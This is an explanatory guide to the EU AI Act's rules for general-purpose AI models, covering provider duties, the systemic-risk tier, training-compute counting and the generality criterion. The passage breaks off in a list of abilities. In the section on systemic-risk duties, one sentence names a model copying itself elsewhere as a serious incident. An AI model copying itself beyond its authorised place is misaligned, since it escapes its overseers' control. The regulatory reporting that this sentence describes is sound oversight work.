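# Who and what the EU AI Act's general-purpose AI rules cover: providers, systemic-risk models, modification and joint development

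## What the AI Act asks of model providers, and who decides what its terms mean

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are working products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, which are further up the supply chain. These models show significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral are the standard examples. The duties in Chapter V fall on a model's provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The provider can be based anywhere in the world.

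The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act in 2021 as a law about AI systems, with heavier rules for riskier uses. The Council, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament added Chapter V, the chapter on models, during the negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Act now regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

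### Models and systems

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text). Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes models as essential components of AI systems that need further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become systems. A chatbot is therefore a system, and the trained network behind it is a model. On its AI Act help site, the European Commission also treats a typical AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as a system because it has some form of interface. It says such an agent contains at least one general-purpose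 AI model. The rules for systems and the rules for general-purpose AI models can therefore both apply.

Lawmakers had a practical reason to regulate models separately from the products built on them. One model can end up in many products, and the companies that build those products have their own duties under the Act. They cannot meet those duties without knowing what the model can do and where it fails, and the model's provider has that knowledge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as the reason for the documentation duties. The most capable models also pose risks that come from what they can do and can spread through every product built on them, so a scheme that sorts products by intended use would tend to miss those risks.

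The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", so the line between a model and a system is less clear than it appears in the recital. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic and regulatory literature and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, and 43 of a model. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a company changes the model if it retrains the parameters, but not if it only builds a new interface.

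Their proposal has no legal force, but one of their cases illustrates the stakes. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, a system, over the personal data OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have stayed embedded in the model throughout.

### Two tiers of duties

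Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has a basic set of duties. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models), a category meant to cover the most advanced models, have additional duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes both sets.

| Who owes it | Article | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| All providers | 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation on the architecture, training, data, computing resources and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request |
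| All providers | 53(1)(b) | Give companies that build the model into their own systems the information they need on its capabilities, limits and integration |
| All providers | 53(1)(c) | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs |
| All providers | 53(1)(d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content |
| Providers outside the EU | 54 | Appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market |
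| Providers of systemic-risk models | 52(1) | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it |
| Providers of systemic-risk models | 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) |
| Providers of systemic-risk models | 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level |
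| Providers of systemic-risk models | 55(1)(c) | Track, document and report serious incidents |
| Providers of systemic-risk models | 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack |

The basic duties are mostly about disclosure. A provider can meet all of them without making its model any safer, and providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some. The additional duties for models with systemic risk govern providers' conduct throughout the model's life. The European Commission expects these providers to assess and mitigate risks continuously, before and after release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, interprets "serious incident" broadly to include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself elsewhere.

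The legal test for the upper tier is capability, and the Act presumes that a model meets it once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOP here means the total number of operations, while hardware makers use FLOPS or FLOP/s for operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would take just under twelve days. Developers often train with shorter, less precise numbers to save time, but the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

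### Who interprets the terms

Phrases like "significant generality" leave a lot to judgement, and the Act contains no test that a company could run to settle whether they apply. Article 96(1) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the Act in practice. The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose AI models on 18 July 2025, after a month of public consultation and about two weeks before the duties began.

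The European Commission's guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission says in the guidelines. But the Commission also says it will base its enforcement on its own interpretation, which probably matters more to a provider deciding what to do this year. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, and under Article 3(47) every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore opens the investigations and sets the fines, as well as writing the guidelines.

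A provider may act on a different reading of the Act from the Commission's, but it then has to persuade the Commission or, failing that, the Court. A company that falls outside the rules under the guidelines' tests faces little risk of action by the Commission while the guidelines remain in place. But the Commission reserves the right to assess each case individually and may amend or withdraw the guidelines, and the Court could read the Act more broadly than the Commission does. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission go beyond interpretation and change the compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that, unlike the guidelines, is binding.

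A company uses the guidelines to work out whether it has duties, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to find measures that would meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers who don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and the European Commission warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards (technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) can do that, and the European Parliament's researchers report that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose AI models.

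### From duties to enforcement

Providers have had to comply with Chapter V since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not punish breaches until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, although it could already make classification decisions, such as designating a model as posing systemic risk. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 15 million euro limit applies to companies with turnover below 500 million euros, so a company with 100 million euros in turnover could be fined up to 15% of that.

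A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission does not expect such a provider to retrain the model, or to make it unlearn material, where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but the provider must disclose and justify any resulting shortfall in compliance. The Commission can already fine the provider of a model released in September 2025 for failing to comply, while the provider of a nearly identical model released in July 2025 still has until the 2027 deadline.

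The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The AI Office used those powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and he reads the requests as a sign of what the AI Office thinks providers should have done by now, including checking their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, which suggests the AI Office had sorted the recipients by tier before it wrote to them.

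According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview but would not name the developers. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

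In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same issue covers an open letter from The Future Society and other groups, who object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about compute use. Their objection is especially strong for classification, because providers estimate their own training compute. The Commission expects a provider whose estimate falls below the threshold to track the actual figure and notify the Commission if it reaches the threshold, but a provider that undercounts may leave the Commission unaware that the model qualifies. If the Commission finds out anyway, it can designate the model itself and fine the provider for failing to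 notify.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before the enforcement powers began. It is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, a delay that does not apply to general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers rewrote the Act's definition of "safety component" and added definitions of two categories of smaller company, but did not change the definitions of "provider", "placing on the market" or "general-purpose AI model". *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent summary, lists eleven changes in all and finds that lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force.

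Article 56(6), in Chapter V, allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. Lawmakers removed that power because, according to the recitals, the codes have limited legal effect anyway. The guidelines of July 2025 describe the old power, so they are out of date on this point.

Two other changes affect model providers indirectly. The AI Office already supervised AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model. With some exceptions, it now also supervises AI systems when the system provider and the model provider are separate companies within the same undertaking. A new Article 4a allows providers of AI models to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases, under safeguards, where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias.

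### The order of decisions

Suppose a company has trained a text model with 30 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and wants to know what these rules require of it. It has six questions to answer. The first is about compute, because the Commission's tests for generality, modification and systemic risk all use it.

1. Which training runs belong to this one model, and how much computation did they take?
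2. Is the model general-purpose? If not, Chapter V does not apply to it.
3. Has anyone placed it on the EU market?
4. If several parties had a hand in it, which of them is the provider?
5. If the company started from someone else's model, did its changes make it a provider in its own right?
6. Is the model a systemic-risk model?

Developers allocate computing resources before a large training run starts, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute beforehand. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins when they make it, possibly months before there is a model to put on the market.

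## What counts as one model, and how to count its training compute

A developer cannot total a model's compute until it knows which training runs belong to that model. Companies often train a base network, tune it into a chatbot, tune it again a few months later and sell each result under its own name. The AI Act does not say which of these versions count as the same model. The European Commission addressed this in its guidelines with a rule about a model's lifecycle.

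### One pre-training run, one model

A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything the same provider later develops from that run, or has someone else develop on its behalf, counts as the same model, whether before or after release. If another company modifies the model on its own behalf, the one-third criterion applies instead.

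If the company in the running example tunes its 30-billion-parameter network into "Version 1" and, a year later, into a much better "Version 2", it has one model. It has two if it pre-trains a new network, even under the old name. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which happened, and the European Commission accepts on its help site that the answer may depend on technical details that are not public. The Commission may ask providers outside the code of practice about such changes.

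Version 2 counts as the same model, so it does not need its own technical documentation, but the company has to update the existing documentation and apply its copyright policy to the new training. For a systemic-risk model, the company also has to include the update in its continuous risk assessment, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

Under the European Commission's earlier working documents, a provider that changed its own model using more than a third of the original training compute would have created a distinct model, according to *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick, notes that the draft cited fine-tuning as one form of modification. The final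 guidelines apply the one-third criterion only to changes made by other companies. The Commission explains that providers make many small changes and some large ones, and that it is hard at present to say which should matter. To provide legal certainty, it therefore treats every version descended from one training run as one model "for now".

The rule provides that certainty but doesn't account for how much a model has changed. A provider could use more compute for later training than for pre-training and still have the same model. Yet a new pre-training run on nearly the same data creates a new model, even if it behaves like the old one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or whole "model families", since closely related models often, but not always, behave similarly. The lifecycle rule partly does this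 by grouping all models derived from one base network, but it doesn't group models derived from successive base networks.

The rule is also hard to apply in some cases. Clifford Chance reads it to mean that a new large pre-training run by the same provider creates a new model. But a provider can load the old parameters and train them on another ten trillion tokens of general text. This is further development of the old model, and arguably also a foundational run on a large amount of data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) warns that continuous and multi-stage training make it harder to identify a discrete "training run". It is one of six outside studies that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, from an expert project that also informed the guidelines.

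Distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger parent, makes it similarly hard to tell whether the result is a new model. A student that starts from random parameters and has its own large training run looks like one, but the European Commission lists distillation among the techniques a provider may use to develop a model, and says it understands "model" broadly. The answer matters most for the small, cheap versions of leading models, which carry the heavier duties if they count as part of the same model but may carry only the basic ones if they are separate.

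### Updates to models from before August 2025

The lifecycle rule also determines how long the provider of an older model can wait to comply. The 2027 deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 covers those models throughout their lifecycle. In August 2025 Clifford Chance said only that this "would lend weight to an argument" for including later updates. The European Commission has since written on its help site that the transition period may still cover a release made today.

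If the company in the running example released Version 1 in June 2025 and releases Version 2 in December 2026, Version 2 also has the 2027 deadline, however much training went into it. Clifford Chance thinks that if another company significantly modified Version 1, it would have to comply straight away for the modified model. Until August 2027, providers therefore have a reason to build on an old base instead of starting again.

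### Two definitions of training compute

In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which clearly includes pre-training and fine-tuning. For a systemic-risk model, and for deciding whether a model is one, it is the cumulative training compute, which generally means all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

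The narrow count therefore applies to the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models, and the cumulative count to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. For the one-third criterion, a provider uses whichever count fits the original model. Because the choice of count depends on the model's class, the provider can do the cumulative count first. If the result is below 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has not designated the model, the narrow count applies to the other tests.

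The cumulative count has a basis in Recital 111 of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces on its help site. The recital refers to activities and methods intended to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission introduced the narrow count itself, but is not consistent about it. Its help site describes the 10^23 test in terms of cumulative compute as well. A small model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP of parameter updates and 3 × 10^22 FLOP of synthetic data generation is therefore below the threshold under the guidelines and above it under the help site's wording. The guidelines are the more formal text, so the narrow count is probably the right one, but a provider this close to the threshold should not rely on it.

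### What the cumulative count includes

The European Commission gives examples on both sides and warns that the list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

| Computation | Does it count? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Yes | In every case |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Including samples the developer discards |
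| Training weights that the developer merges, averages or starts from | Yes | Including weights that existed beforehand |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
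| Training the parent model in distillation | No | Even if the parent is the same model |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | Even if the auxiliary model is the same model |
| Recomputing activations (intermediate results) to save memory | No | The developer repeats calculations it has already done |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. The Commission does not extend this reasoning to whole experiments, such as training several candidate networks and releasing the best, although the rejected networks serve much the same purpose as the 90 rejected samples. Erben and colleagues would exclude discarded branches because they advance the field in general more than any one model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* argues that such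 exclusions, along with the one for recomputation, let developers exploit the rules by leaving large parts of their work out of the count. This objection seems stronger for discarded branches than for recomputation, which does not add to what the model learns.

The exclusion for public synthetic data also means that a provider close to the threshold could lower its total by publishing the data it generated. The Commission does not say how accessible the data must be, or by when.

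The guidelines suggest that when networks' weights are merged, the training compute of every network should be added together. If a developer combines ten networks, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one larger network, the total is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, because combining networks does not necessarily create new capabilities, though they concede that developers could use this rule to hide compute. If the merged networks share a base model, they would count its compute once. The Commission does not address double counting of a shared base, but there is no good reason to count the same training run twice.

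### The two formulas

The European Commission offers two ways to estimate the total. The first works from the network's architecture:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the network processes a token with about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. For the running example:

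6 × 30 billion × 8 trillion = 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP

The second formula works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second and U the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. Suppose the company used 2,000 chips with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (989 trillion operations a second) at 40% utilisation for 21 days, or 1,814,400 seconds:

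2,000 × 1,814,400 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is about 14 times the 10^23 FLOP threshold and about a seventh of the 10^25 threshold. Under the lifecycle rule, training compute added after release also counts, so later updates could still take the model over 10^25. They would have to add nearly 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times the compute used in the original run.

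The same arithmetic gives the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose 100 billion of the 8 trillion tokens are unpublished text that the company selected from a trillion tokens generated by a 70-billion-parameter model. Generating text takes only forward passes, so the trillion tokens took 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The cumulative count rises to about 1.58 × 10^24 FLOP, while the narrow count stays at 1.44 × 10^24.

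### How estimates go wrong

The largest error comes from using the first formula on the wrong kind of network. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Take one with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any given token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

| Parameters used for P | Result | Against the 10^25 threshold |
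|---|---|---|
| Active: 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |
| Total: 671 billion | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Above |

The active parameter count is the right one to use because the idle parameters take no part in the calculation, as Erben and colleagues say explicitly. The European Commission limits the formula to "some dense" language models but defines P as the total number of parameters, so a provider that overlooks the word "dense" could overcount compute eighteenfold. The hardware formula avoids this mistake because idle experts use no chip time.

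The first formula also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the network relates each token to others in the input. This computation is small for short inputs but can rival the rest for very long ones. In a footnote, the Commission judges whether it is safe to ignore by comparing the input's length with the number of parameters, but practically every language model passes that test. Comparing the input's length with the network's width, the number of values that represent each token, would be more informative.

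In the hardware formula, utilisation is the uncertain input. The company in the running example would report 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP if it guessed 30%, and 1.8 × 10^24 if it guessed 50%, the figure the Commission assumed in its worked examples. Using the wrong peak speed can also distort the result. Halving the precision of the numbers typically doubles a chip's speed, so a company that trains with 8-bit numbers but looks up the 16-bit peak could report half the true total.

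Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Part of the gap may come from work, such as recomputation, that the hardware formula counts and the architecture formula omits. They recommended that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which would reduce the typical discrepancy to a factor of about 1.18. The European Commission instead lets providers choose any method, as long as they document their assumptions and uncertainties and the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A gap of 1.4 can exceed that margin. If the higher estimate is correct, a provider that reported the lower one is off by 40%, whereas a provider that reported the higher one when the lower is correct is off by 29%.

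The margin can also leave it unclear whether a model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 allows for a true value anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 leaves the same doubt. The Commission tells providers to notify if "the estimated value" meets the threshold, which suggests that the test uses the central estimate. But it also says that notification may be due once a provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold, so a provider with an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 may still have to notify.

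The same uncertainty affects the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. One of the Commission's reference models, with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, has an estimated training compute of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, but the true figure could be as low as 9.1 × 10^22. The uncertainty matters less here because the 10^23 criterion is only indicative.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that regulators have no independent technical way to verify that a compute figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. The documentation behind an estimate therefore matters a good deal, especially when the estimate is near a threshold.

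### Rollouts, teachers and everyday use

The compute used in borderline cases, such as fine-tuning, used to be too small to matter. Erben and colleagues put the supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 1% of its pre-training compute. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute went into training after pre-training, much of it reinforcement learning.

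In reinforcement learning, a language model makes many attempts at a problem, called rollouts. A grader scores them, and training then pushes the model towards the better ones. The compute used to generate rollouts belongs in the cumulative count because they contribute to the model's capabilities. They also amount to unpublished synthetic data, so the failed attempts count too. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the grader but does not mention the compute used to run it, which the general rule seems to include.

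It is harder to say whether the narrow count includes rollouts. Producing a rollout does not change any parameters, but the update cannot happen without it, so "directly contributing" could be read to exclude or include it. Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase and read it to cover any computation whose output depends on the model's current state, which would include rollouts. Their case study is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so the choice of reading changes its count by a factor of more than 500. The ratio is not that large for language models today, but a provider that generates ten attempts for each one it trains on would use about three times as much compute on rollouts as on updates.

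Distillation and synthetic data overlap in a similar way. If a large model generates answers and a small one trains on them, the developer counts the compute used to generate the answers, unless it publishes the answers, but not the compute used to train the large model. In classic distillation, the large model computes probabilities for each next token in existing text, and the small model learns to match them. The Commission excludes the large model's training compute here too, but does not say whether the compute used to run the large model counts. Erben and colleagues would count it, and the Commission's general rule probably covers it too.

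If the company in the running example had a 400-billion-parameter teacher process all 8 trillion tokens, the teacher's forward passes would take 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the compute used for the student's own training. The total would be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within the 30% margin of the threshold.

The lifecycle rule leaves unclear how to count compute when a provider trains several versions from one base network. Suppose a provider uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train the base network and then 2.5 × 10^24 on each of two versions, one for conversation and one for programming. Each version took 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the base training. If the two are legally one model, the total could be 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's definition covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the programming work contributed nothing to the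 conversational version. Counting each version separately therefore makes more technical sense, but the guidelines do not specify this method, and their broad notion of a model supports the higher figure.

Computation used to answer users does not count towards training compute, even when a model improves its answers by reasoning at length, because the recital covers only computation before deployment. But the European Commission wants providers to track training compute throughout the model's lifecycle, including well after its first release. These positions are consistent only if "deployment" means the deployment of each successive version.

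Providers can also save the answers a model gives its users and train the next version on them. Because providers generated those answers to serve customers rather than to enhance the model, the recital's wording would exclude the compute used to generate them from the training total, but the guidelines' rule on unpublished synthetic data would include it. A 30-billion-parameter model that writes 100 trillion tokens for its users uses about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times the compute that the company in the running example used for training.

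## Whether a model is general-purpose

Once a company knows its model's training compute, it can judge whether the model is general-purpose. The AI Act defines the term in one long sentence, and providers have to work out how to apply it.

### The definition and its recitals

Article 3(63) mainly requires a model to display "significant generality" and to be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". It is hard to see how a model could meet one requirement without the other, and the recitals mention them together.

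Most of the remaining wording prevents providers from avoiding the rules because of how they train or release a model. The definition mentions training on a large amount of data with self-supervision, where a model learns by predicting missing or upcoming parts of the data, without human labels. The word "including" makes this an example rather than a condition, and Recital 97 also lists reinforcement learning among the usual training methods. The definition applies regardless of how the provider places the model on the market, whether as a free download or a paid online service.

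The model must also be able to "be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". Nearly all capable models meet this condition, but a provider could use cryptography to lock a model to one device or application, as Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another of the six studies for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. A model locked this way might fall outside the definition despite its abilities. A final clause excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

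Recital 98 of the AI Act comes closest to giving a numerical threshold for generality. Under it, models with at least a billion parameters, trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality" and to perform a wide range of tasks competently. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. Neither recital specifies how much data is "large", or when a generative model is too specialised to qualify.

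### The Commission's criterion

The European Commission turned these recitals into an indicative criterion with two parts. A model should normally count as general-purpose if:

- its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP, and
- it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text.

The Commission considers general-purpose models too varied for a list of required tasks, and it wanted a test that many companies could apply easily, so it based the test on training compute. Compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so one threshold can replace two. A provider can also estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and may consider benchmarks later.

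The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Models that generate images or video usually do fewer things, but the Commission includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content. A model needs to generate only one of these three types of content. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the guidelines, adds that a model can still be general-purpose after a developer has tuned it to be especially good at one task or in one domain.

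The 30-billion-parameter model in the running example meets both parts, because it generates text and its 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP is well above the threshold. It closely resembles the only in-scope example in the guidelines, a model trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 FLOP. The company should therefore treat it as general-purpose, and tuning it to answer customers' questions about insurance would not change that.

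### Why the threshold rose tenfold

The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP. The AI Office had looked at models with about a billion parameters and concluded that developers typically used about that much compute to train them. The European Commission later removed several of these models, which had taken less than 10^23 FLOP to train, from its reference list because it thought they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Academic groups and other non-commercial developers had trained them purely for research.

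This is a reasonable argument about whom to regulate, but it has little to do with generality. A university's model can do as many things as a company's model of the same size and training. The higher threshold mainly spares developers of small models from the duties, and it still covers many models. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, when the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used this much compute and another 126 that possibly did.

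The Commission also changed the legal form of the test. The AI Office's draft used a rebuttable presumption: unless there was evidence to the contrary, a text or image model was general-purpose if it was above the threshold and not if it was below. The final guidelines use an "indicative criterion" that is wrong only "exceptionally". The practical difference is probably small, since the Commission's help site still describes 10^23 FLOP as the threshold at which a model is "presumed" to be general-purpose.

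### Exceptions in both directions

A model is general-purpose if it has generality and can competently do a wide range of tasks. Meeting the criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, therefore treats the "wide range of distinct tasks" as the fundamental requirement and the criterion as secondary.

The European Commission gives nine examples of models that are out of scope:

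| What the model does | Training compute (FLOP) | Does it meet the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text but cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No, too little compute |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes, it generates text |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 | Yes, it generates speech |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes, sung lyrics count as speech |
| Generates sound effects | 10^24 | Yes, it can produce poor-quality speech |
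| Increases the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No, it has none of the listed outputs |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No, it has none of the listed outputs |

The Commission considers each of the eight models at 10^24 FLOP out of scope on the condition that it can competently do only the narrow set of tasks described. A transcription model that can also translate, summarise and answer questions about a recording might well be in scope, even if its provider sells it only for transcription. A provider that relies on this exception should test what else its model can do and keep the results. The guidelines have a procedure for contesting a systemic-risk classification but none for claiming that a model is too narrow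 to be general-purpose, so the provider has to make this judgement itself and defend it if the Commission asks.

The two image-editing examples don't fit the criterion as written. The criterion covers models that generate images from text, and a model that only sharpens photographs does not do that. The AI Office's draft covered any model that could generate images, and the Commission probably carried over the reasoning without adjusting it. The models are out of scope whether or not they meet the criterion.

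None of the nine examples shows a general-purpose model that fails the criterion. The draft had one, a speech model that matched general-purpose text models on benchmarks. The Commission no longer needed that example once speech counted as language, but did not replace it. Small distilled models are probably the most likely candidates. A company that trains a new 3-billion-parameter student on 5 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The count excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If the student learns enough from its teacher to write, translate, program and solve problems competently, it meets the legal definition.

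The AI Office had suggested that a model trained only on code could rebut the presumption, because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The European Commission also dropped this example from the final guidelines, where it counts code as text and does not mention code-only models. Writing, debugging and explaining software look like distinct tasks, and programs can do a very wide range of things. Providers of large code models should probably assume that their models are in scope.

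### The conflict with Recital 98

The Commission says that 10^23 FLOP is about what developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 16.7 trillion tokens. Larger models reach the threshold with much less data. The table applies the same formula to the running example and to four of the eight unnamed reference models in the Commission's annex.

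| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 27.8 trillion |
| Model D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10.8 trillion |
| Model G | 2.6 billion | About 10 trillion | About 1.5 × 10^23 | 6.4 trillion |
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 4.4 trillion |
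| Running example | 30 billion | 8 trillion | 1.44 × 10^24 | 0.56 trillion |

Model A has more than six times as many parameters as Model C, but it is below the threshold and Model C is above it. This is hard to reconcile with Recital 98, which has separate conditions for parameters and data. Model A has well over a billion parameters, and 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount of data by most standards. The Commission has replaced the two conditions with the product of parameters and data, so more of one makes up for less of the other. If the Commission replied that the threshold defines what "large" means, then 3.3 trillion tokens would not be large for Model A, while 0.56 trillion would be large for a model with 30 billion parameters.

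Model C creates less of a conflict. Under the recital, a model with at least a billion parameters and a lot of training data counts as general, but smaller models can also be general.

Training compute also doesn't depend on whether the data is new or repeated. Model G's developer trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which takes as much compute as training it once on 10 trillion different tokens. The model would probably have learned about many more subjects from the 10 trillion different tokens.

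If a dispute over a model like Model A reached the Court of Justice, the Court would probably give the recital more weight than the guidelines, because lawmakers adopted the recital as part of the Act.

### Measuring generality directly

Burden and colleagues propose to test what a model can do instead of counting the compute that went into it. They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities, which two of them had helped to derive in earlier work, partly from psychological theories of human intelligence, and select four domains:

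- **Attention and search:** focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria.
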